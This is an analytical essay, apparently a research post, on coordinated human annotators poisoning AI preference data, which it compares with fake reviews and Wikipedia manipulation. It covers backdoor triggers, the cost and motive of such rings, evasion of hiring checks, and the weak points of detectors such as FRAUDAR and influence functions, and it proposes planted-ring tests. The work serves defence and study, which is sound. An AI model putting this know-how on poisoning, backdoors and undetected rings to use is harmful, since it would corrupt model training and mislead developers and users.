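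The records are also split among many companies. The Dutch research group SOMO cites data showing almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. A contractor may know that two workers share a computer but not which answers they preferred, while the developer has only their answers. A ring spread across several contractors might look to each one like a few unrelated people.

The developer can check annotations before training, but checking is expensive. On Wikipedia, vandalising a page takes more effort than undoing the vandalism, according to *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Collaboration in Wikipedia* (2014). With annotation the reverse is true, because a dishonest annotator can record a false choice in a second, while a checker has to read both answers to find it. A developer that rechecked everything would pay for all the work twice.

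Unlike someone rigging Arena, a dishonest annotator has no running score to show whether her false ratings are working. Yang and colleagues note that false preferences affect a model less directly and predictably than false numerical rewards do. Workers often don't know which systems they are training, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Kenyans who labelled data for the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it.

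An attacker can test whether her attack worked by typing her trigger into a chatbot after its release. If nothing happens, she can't tell whether the developer filtered out her choices, used them for another model or received too few of them. She could learn more from stolen data. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, the Mercor breach very likely exposed sensitive information from the companies that hired Mercor to help train their models.

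### What helps the attacker

Fewer people judge each item in AI annotation than in public ratings. The competing products in the Amazon study had a median of 59 reviews and an average rating of 4.2 stars, so one false one-star review would lower a typical one's average by about 0.05 stars. In Anthropic's preference data, one dishonest annotator could decide a comparison alone, although the reward model also learns from similar comparisons.

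Outsiders can't look for suspicious patterns in annotations either. A Wikipedia volunteer uncovered the Woodard campaign from public edits, but developers keep their annotations private. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused even to name the annotation services they had used, according to SOMO. Developers have commercial reasons for this secrecy, but publishing the data could also harm users. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information.

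Complaints give less warning of poisoned preference data than of fake product reviews. People who buy a bad kettle because of fake reviews notice when it breaks, and some of them write one-star reviews. If a chatbot steers a user to PennyHeron, she may pay slightly higher fees and never compare prices. Even if she did, she could not trace the bad advice to an annotator.

A false review reaches people who look at that product, but what a model learns affects its conversations with everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* showed this on a small scale, when ratings from one user changed the answers that other users received. Wide reach also makes crude damage easier to notice. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it had only one model to withdraw, whereas Amazon has to find fake reviews product by product. An attacker who wanted the effect to last would therefore choose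 a less obvious change.

A backdoor is the least noticeable of these attacks. A review ring has to move the average rating that shoppers see, and a Wikipedia ring has to change text that other editors can read. But in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the corrupted reward model did as well as a clean one on ordinary prompts.

The damage may also stay dormant through part of the training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested backdoors planted by corrupting 0.5% or 2% of the example answers that a model learns from before preference training. Preference training on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero for every model size tested. When the researchers also corrupted part of the preference data, the rate rose sharply, and they concluded that the clean training had only deactivated the backdoor.

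That conclusion holds only if the false preferences do less damage on their own, but it suggests that clean preference training may not fully repair earlier harm. A developer might test a model, find nothing wrong and then revive the old behaviour with a later batch of annotations.

### Who would pay for false judgments?

Amazon sellers buy fake reviews steadily and at known prices, so the agents who arrange them have an income to protect and a reason to refine the instructions they give reviewers. No comparable trade in false preference judgments is known.

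AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an undercover investigation of the trade in annotators' accounts. Outlier pays contractors according to the country they live in, so people in poorer countries buy or rent accounts registered in richer ones. A Kenyan worker whom the reporters call Victor said he had worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. Everyone whose motive the reporters describe was in the trade for money.

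Cost alone would probably not deter a poisoner. One dealer asked AlgorithmWatch's reporter for $150 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. At that price, 50 accounts would cost $7,500, and the developer would then pay wages for the false judgments. The return is much less certain, because PennyHeron couldn't choose which company's model its annotators trained and would struggle to tell whether they had brought in any customers. It would be simpler for PennyHeron to fill websites with praise for itself.

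The lack of a market also makes attacks harder for developers to detect. Review sellers can be caught because they use the same reviewers for different buyers. An attacker who recruits a group for a single operation leaves no such overlap for investigators to find.

People pay for manipulation that brings no direct profit. Qatar was a client of the public relations firm whose middlemen rewrote Wikipedia articles, and the group that the Wikimedia Foundation banned in 2021 wanted to promote China's aims. Businesses have a reason to damage their competitors, and someone on Reddit offered $5 for a one-star review of a product. Activists may need no payment at all. The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging AI training already belonged to the workforce and did not mention anyone paying for the sabotage.

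These cases show that some groups will make the effort without a profit, but they are weaker evidence that such groups would choose annotation, because nearly all of them used channels open to anyone. As long as planted web pages can influence chatbots, a government has little reason to spend months getting a ring hired as annotators. If developers became much better at filtering web text, the annotation workforce would become a more attractive target.

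North Korea has shown that a state can place workers in foreign companies under false identities. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) summarises research by IBM X-Force and Flare. Recruiters interview candidates, assign them identities and coach them through job applications. The scheme brings in about $500 million a year, and a single worker may earn more than $300,000. Some workers also steal company information or extort their employers.

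An annotator who recorded obviously bad judgments would put that income at risk. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from a website that specialises in North Korea, says that the workers don't necessarily share the intent or technical skill of the country's hacking units, although the two groups sometimes collaborate. BISI's *North Korea Uses AI-Generated Workers to Infiltrate European Firms* warns that jobs in AI may give the workers access to training data and safety mechanisms. North Korea could probably attempt annotator poisoning, but no public evidence suggests that it has wanted to.

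### When honest annotators share a view

If most of a developer's annotators come from one region and hold similar opinions on abortion or gun control, their choices will lean in one direction even when nobody lies or coordinates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that preference training can reinforce politically unbalanced judgments in models, and that this seems to be related to who the evaluators are.

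The developer may itself have caused a lean in AI preference data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses the difficulty of selecting representative evaluators separately from the danger that individuals will poison the data. It notes that OpenAI had selected evaluators who agreed with its researchers' judgments, a choice that affects whose preferences end up in the data.

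It is reasonable to draw the line at deception, either about the judgment or about how the group got into the sample. Annotators who were recruited in the ordinary way and answered honestly did what the developer paid them to do, so if the result is one-sided, that is a sampling fault. If a political campaign secretly placed 50 supporters in the workforce and told them to answer sincerely, no judgment would be false, so this would not be annotator poisoning as defined here, but the campaign would still have rigged the sample.

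A group with sincere opinions can also end up poisoning the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about reward models that combine the preferences of people with different aims into a single score. Such a model behaves like a Borda count, as Arena's ranking does, so annotators can gain by misreporting what they prefer. An annotator who wants chatbots to be brief might mark the shorter answer as better even when she prefers the longer one. This is poisoning, even though her general opinion is sincere, because she recorded a false judgment to change the model.

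The distinction matters because correcting a sampling fault can make an attack more powerful. Suppose there are two equally large groups of users, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer answer A. A fair sample would give A 50%. If the developer has 80 annotators from the first group and only 20 from the second, A gets 62%. Weighting the two groups equally returns A to 50% without excluding anyone.

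Now suppose that ten of the 20 annotators registered in the second group are impostors who always choose A. Without the weighting, they would raise A's share from 62% to 69%. With it, each of them counts as two and a half people, and A's share rises from 50% to 67.5%. The developer added the weighting for fairness, but it gives the impostors more influence. People in Kenya can work through Canadian and Italian accounts, so a developer shouldn't assume that an account's registered country is correct.

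Excluding everyone who leans the same way would be worse, because it would remove honest people for their opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends more diversity among evaluators, if developers go about it in the right way. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from no real opinion to genuine preference, and argue that developers should find out where responses fall before combining them. A lean caused by a question's wording is neither an attack nor a shared view, and hiring a more diverse group may not remove it.

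### Does controlled hiring keep a ring out?

The older cases arguably exaggerate the threat, because review sites and Wikipedia let strangers contribute while annotation companies select their workers. There is some evidence for this. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies all contributors' identities, monitors their behaviour and investigates suspicious accounts. A man called Mugo, who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. A student who worked for Outlier in Germany had also noticed many more bans.

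The black market is also unreliable. AlgorithmWatch's reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it, because the dealer kept asking for more. An attacker who needed 50 working accounts by a certain date could lose a lot of money that way.

Amazon has also blocked at least 1,800 North Korean impostors who applied for jobs since April 2024, according to its head of security, quoted by the Romanian news site Digi24 in *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*.

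But the same sources show that selection fails often enough to matter. Mugo had 40 accounts, if his story is true. Had they all worked for the developer with 1,000 annotators, they would have supplied 4% of its labels, close to the share that planted a backdoor in some experiments. Another dealer claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day, though he may have been exaggerating. He used the reporter's Spanish phone number and a connection that appeared to come from a home in Spain, and got as far as a request for photo identification. The reporter stopped there, so we don't know whether the account would have passed.

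Rented accounts are a harder problem for these companies because the owner is a real person who can pass the checks with genuine documents and then hand over the password. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered real and fake training accounts for sale, and that Facebook removed about 40 of the groups.

North Korean workers got jobs at more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2024, according to US Justice Department figures reported by Digi24. When employers tightened their online hiring, the workers began paying real people to attend interviews for them. A Google security adviser recalled that when he told a client one of its employees was a North Korean agent, the client asked whether he was sure, because the man was one of its best workers. The group that the Wikimedia Foundation banned in 2021 had gained positions of trust on Wikipedia,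 and the bribes at Amazon went to people the company had hired.

The sceptic therefore has the weaker case on entry. Hiring checks reduce the number of impostors and make a large ring expensive to maintain, but organised groups get past them. The bans also came mostly from efforts to stop wage fraud, which pays best when one operator runs many accounts for long hours. Someone who needed only 21 accounts could give each one to a different person in a different home and ask for a few hours a week. Outlier's success against people like Mugo is little evidence that it would notice such a group.

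The sceptic has a stronger case about motive. Apart from the one anonymous saboteur, the impostors and cheats in these reports wanted wages, secrets or ransom money. But a manager who already has workers, accounts and disguised internet connections could start selling judgments by giving his workers little more than a new instruction. He would have more trouble telling a buyer which company's model those judgments would train.

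## Which detection methods would work on AI preference data?

Amazon sellers who buy reviews can be detected because, as He and colleagues found, they share a small pool of reviewers. Searching a developer's annotation records for similar overlap would reveal much less, since annotators usually don't choose what they judge. The developer would need other evidence, and the company that supplied the annotators may hold much of it.

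### A ring of 20 among 1,000 annotators

Suppose a developer gives each of 100,000 comparisons to three people picked at random from 1,000 annotators, 20 of whom secretly belong to a ring. Each annotator makes 300 judgments.

The chance that two particular annotators both receive a given comparison is 3/1,000 × 2/999, or about 6 in a million, so two annotators share about 0.6 comparisons on average. The ring contains 190 pairs of members, which share about 114 comparisons in total. To decide a comparison, the ring needs at least two of the three votes:

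comparisons the ring decides = 100,000 × (190 × 980 + 1,140) / 166,167,000 ≈ 113

Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators belong to a ring that votes together, and three annotators chosen at random label each comparison. If the developer keeps the majority's choice, the ring decides the result when at least two of the three are members. This is true of 187,340 of the 166,167,000 possible groups of three, so the ring decides about 0.1% of the results, although its members supply 2% of the labels.

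By contrast, 20 Amazon reviewers who agree to promote the same ten products can each review all ten, so each of the 190 pairs of reviewers has ten products in common. The annotators can't choose their 113 comparisons, and few of these may concern the subject the ring cares about.

Random assignment limits the ring but also removes the evidence, since any other 20 annotators would share about 114 comparisons too. The older detectors would fail in different ways:

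- GSRank starts with groups of reviewers who have at least three products in common. About 11,500 pairs of annotators would share three or more comparisons by chance, and only about four of those pairs would come from the ring.
- CopyCatch, with the limits of 20 users and five Pages used earlier, would find nothing, because only three people ever judge the same comparison.
- FRAUDAR looks for unusually dense blocks, and the ring's block is no denser than anyone else's.

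A developer could instead check whether people who judged the same comparison agree about it. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), a study of online workers who label data, identifies adversaries from how often each pair of annotators agrees. This requires pairs with many items in common, but in the example more than half of the pairs have none.

Pooling the ring's votes helps only if the developer already has suspects. If honest annotators agree 65% of the time, an ordinary group of 20 will agree on about 74 of its 114 shared judgments, while a ring that always votes together will agree on all 114. A developer with a list of 20 suspects would easily notice the difference. Without a list, it would have to search about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups. About four in five honest pairs never disagree, mostly because they share at most one comparison, so it would be easy to find 20 innocent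 people who never disagree with each other.

Tests on other kinds of data can look more encouraging because the colluders in them answer more tasks. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), simulated colluders answered every task, all giving the same answer, until malicious workers supplied half of the labels. A majority vote that corrected for who answers which tasks withstood them better than a simple majority vote. That correction would change nothing if tasks were assigned at random, because everyone would be equally likely to receive each task.

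Annotators judge more of the same comparisons when the pool is small. If 30 doctors judge 3,000 medical comparisons, with three doctors on each, any two doctors share about 21 comparisons on average, which is enough to start measuring how often they agree. But five colluding doctors would also decide about 6% of the results.

### Evidence from peer review

Academic conferences resemble specialist annotation, because organisers assign papers to a limited pool of experts. Reviewers can first bid for papers they want, and some have colluded by bidding for each other's work. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) planted collusion rings in two realistic sets of bids. Every detection algorithm it tested missed some rings that were larger than any honest group with similarly dense bidding. The study concluded that records of bids and authors are not enough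 to detect the rings, and suggested adding information such as reviewers' publication histories.

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with 100 papers and 140 reviewers, all played by a language model. In one version, 18 reviewers colluded in eight small rings. The detector FRAUDAR flagged 97 reviewers, including 15 of the colluders. This was hardly better than picking reviewers at random, since 15% of those flagged were colluders, compared with 13% of all reviewers. With only the strongest bids counted, FRAUDAR flagged 36 reviewers, six of them colluders. Another detector, TellTail, flagged about four reviewers and was usually right, but it missed about 15 of the 18 colluders.

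The detectors had trouble identifying colluders because honest experts in the same field bid to review the same papers. The simulated colluders had also picked targets that matched their own expertise, though they didn't change tactics in response to the detectors. A developer that sends all its legal questions to lawyers should expect similar trouble telling colluding raters from honest ones.

### Agreement about a subject

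Ring members who never judge the same comparison may still judge comparisons about the same subject. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons include an answer that recommends PennyHeron, and each annotator judges three of those 1,000. Honest annotators choose that answer 40% of the time, while ring members always choose it. The overall rate at which annotators choose it rises only from 40% to 41.2%, which would be easy to miss.

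Checking individual annotators works better, but three judgments each are too few. All 20 ring members would choose PennyHeron all three times, but so would about 63 of the 980 honest annotators. If each annotator judged ten such comparisons, the expected number of honest annotators who chose it every time would fall to 0.1. The developer could therefore send more PennyHeron comparisons to the roughly 83 people who chose it all three times. It would have to mix them with other work, because a ring member who noticed a run of questions about money transfers might start answering honestly.

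This test also works only if the developer thinks to check for PennyHeron. The developer could check every company and politician named in the answers, but each additional name would cast suspicion on more innocent people.

Annotators who write their own prompts leave more evidence of an attack. To plant a backdoor, several ring members have to put the same trigger in their prompts, and few honest annotators would use a rare word like "SUDO". A developer could build a graph linking annotators to the words they type and search it the way FRAUDAR searches a graph of reviewers and products, giving common words little weight. This use of the method is untested, and a ring could try to avoid detection by using an ordinary phrase as its trigger. Its members could also use different versions of a trigger, since *PoisonBench* found that models often react to variations that were not in their training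 data.

### Which records a developer would have

Little is public about what annotation vendors pass on to their clients, so the third column of this table is inferred from who recruits the annotators, who pays them and who runs the software.

| Method | Records it needs | Would a developer who buys labels have them? | Value against a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-target graph | Who judged each comparison | Only if the vendor gives each annotator a lasting ID | Low with random assignment, higher in small specialist pools |
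| Lockstep timing | When each person made each choice | Probably, if its own software collects the choices | Low |
| Text and style matching | Prompts or explanations that annotators wrote | Yes, if the task asks for them | Useful for finding a shared trigger |
| Technical account linking | Devices, internet connections, identity documents and payments | Usually not | High against one person with many accounts |
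| Permanent log | All of the above, kept for years | Only if its contracts require it | High once there is a suspect |

Lockstep timing is weak evidence of collusion among paid annotators, because hundreds of them may start work when a vendor opens a project. It would be more suspicious if 20 accounts began to favour the same kind of answer in the same week, but new instructions from the vendor would also change many honest annotators' choices at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also bias paid annotators in a structured way. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of research on online labour, describes methods that classify workers by how long they take over tasks. Those methods should catch people who click without reading, but not a careful member of a colluding group.

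Style matching has little text to compare, because most records contain only a choice between two answers. Some projects also ask annotators to explain their choices, but a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone held the preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people compared AI answers and justified each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and their justifications were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer therefore can't reliably discover tampering by asking annotators whether the recorded choices are theirs.

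Technical account linking, which Wikipedia does with CheckUser, should work well on preference data, because random assignment doesn't hide a shared laptop or bank account. It would work best against operators like Mugo, who said he ran 40 accounts. But vendors hold most of this evidence, and each has it only for its own workers. The developer could ask every vendor to convert device and payment details into codes by the same method, and then match the codes without seeing the details. Privacy law might restrict this, and matching would not expose 20 colluders who work from their own homes and receive their own pay.

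According to the 2018 survey, network analysis is less suitable for marketplaces where workers don't communicate. Annotators communicate in Facebook groups, where people also trade accounts, but the vendor's records don't show this. The research assistants who studied Amazon reviews got around the same problem by joining the relevant groups. A developer could do this without a vendor's help, and the people it caught recruiting there would make up the list of suspects that the agreement test needs.

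To use such a lead, the developer would need a permanent log of who judged each comparison and when, the exact prompt and answers, the order the answers appeared in, the choice, and every model trained on it. In the example, the developer could then find all 6,000 of the ring's labels and know which models to retrain. Many existing datasets would not allow this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items and timing information that their own checks need.

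Even large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, that people found only by looking through the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the scores would have changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Honest annotators who look like a ring

Any detector needs a baseline for honest annotators, whose choices vary a great deal. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference tasks typically have no "true label", because people can legitimately prefer different answers. Vendors therefore can't score annotators against correct answers, as they could for a task like spotting cats in photographs.

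Agreement with other people is a weak substitute. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's annotators only 63% of the time, and Wu's participants matched the same dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An annotator who normally agrees 63% of the time and then flips one label in four would still agree about 56.5% of the time, so this measure would not distinguish her from Wu's honest participants.

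In a 2026 position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues studied how often people contradict themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rate AI answers or prompts on a numerical scale. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When the typical PRISM annotator rated two very similar items, the two scores clearly differed more than half the time.

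A developer might respond by removing the least consistent annotators, the step that flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, so removing them changed whose opinions counted as well as reducing noise. The paper does not establish whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a vendor could not use those traits to screen for it when hiring.

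False labels are easy to hide among so many contradictions, and honest groups can look coordinated. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content as more harmful on average than the other half. A program that detects rings by looking for people who agree with each other and differ from everyone else might flag them, although nothing suggests they coordinated.

A consistency filter could even help a ring, because members following the same instructions will probably be more consistent than honest people. If a developer removed the less consistent half of the 980 honest annotators and kept the whole ring, the ring's share would rise from 2% to 3.9%.

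*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few whose data was very poor, and contrasts this with the approach in OpenAI's 2022 paper. Filtering by agreement removes some minority opinions, and a ring member could still pass by answering honestly on everything except her target.

Even an accurate detector would flag many honest annotators. If it caught all 20 ring members and wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 honest annotators, 49 of the 69 people flagged would be innocent. Having someone else check the flagged annotators' labels would be fairer than dismissing the annotators.

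### Detectors built for preference data

Several recent studies look for bad labels instead of coordinated people. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thoroughly tested of these methods. An influence function estimates how much each training example raises or lowers a model's error on a small set of trusted examples. A label that raises the error is suspicious.

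The researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and flipped some labels to favor longer answers (6.56% of the data) or flattering ones (4.17%). Their method reached an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing. It also found real errors in the original data, where people judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels.

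The flipped labels imitated careless annotators, and nobody tried to evade the detector. The detector also depends on choosing the right trusted examples. To find the length bias, the researchers used comparisons in which the better answer was short. When they took trusted examples from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, so a developer who knew what to look for could easily collect them, but one who had never heard of PennyHeron would have no reason to collect trusted comparisons about it.

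Other methods correct the data without identifying who damaged it. *RE-PO* (2025) assigns each label a confidence and gives less weight to doubtful ones. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number, but the "preferred" answer added a long stretch of irrelevant text, and RE-PO gave that label a confidence of about 0.04. Shi and colleagues used their safety features to discard comparisons in which the preferred answer looked less safe than the rejected one, and the reward model's safety improved. Methods like these should catch conspicuous errors, but a ring may not make any if it only has to prefer one acceptable answer over another.

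Poisoned data with honest labels is even harder to find. Duan and colleagues tested detectors on their doctored pictures, which had misled honest annotators. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best detector based on reward scores caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs.

Routine quality checks also work poorly. Wu flipped 10% of a dataset's labels at random, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. More sensitive statistical tests did detect the damage, but they require the developer to train several models or have a copy of the data that it knows is clean.

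*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* limits the damage that any set of false labels could do. Flipping a label does more damage when the two answers being compared differ more, so the method measures that difference in each comparison. It then deletes or gives less weight to the comparisons that could do the most damage, whoever labelled them.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the model had drifted from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped the most damaging comparisons, deletion cut this drift from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker with a specific target, the best version reduced it by only 9.3% compared with a simpler defence.

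This defence comes closest, of the detectors and defences described here, to dealing with an attacker who adapts. Its mathematical guarantee covers every possible set of flips up to a limit, so it holds even if the attacker knows the method. But the guarantee applies only to a simplified kind of model, and only if the developer doesn't underestimate the number of flips. When there are few false labels, the defence can do more harm than the attack because it throws away good data. The ring of 20 could flip at most 2% of the labels, far below the 20% to 30% at which the defence clearly helped.

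### Planting a ring on purpose

No known study has planted a coordinated ring among the annotators of a preference dataset and tried to find it. A developer could run this test and would know which annotators belonged to the ring. Researchers studying fake reviews lacked that kind of ground truth for years.

Some quality checks already include comparisons with a known answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people answers from two models, one known to be better, and uses their choices to judge how reliable they are. This identifies careless people, but ring members could pass by choosing the better answer whenever the topic they wanted to influence didn't come up.

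To test how well it detects rings, the developer could change 20 annotators' choices on one subject in a copy of its past records, then count how many of the 20 its detector finds and how many honest people it flags. Repeating the test with smaller rings, and with members who falsify only one label in four, would show where detection fails. For a more realistic test, the developer could hire 20 people through the usual vendors, give them secret instructions and keep their labels out of training. Those people should then read how the detector works and try again, because the first attempt would show only whether the developer can catch a ring that isn't trying to hide.
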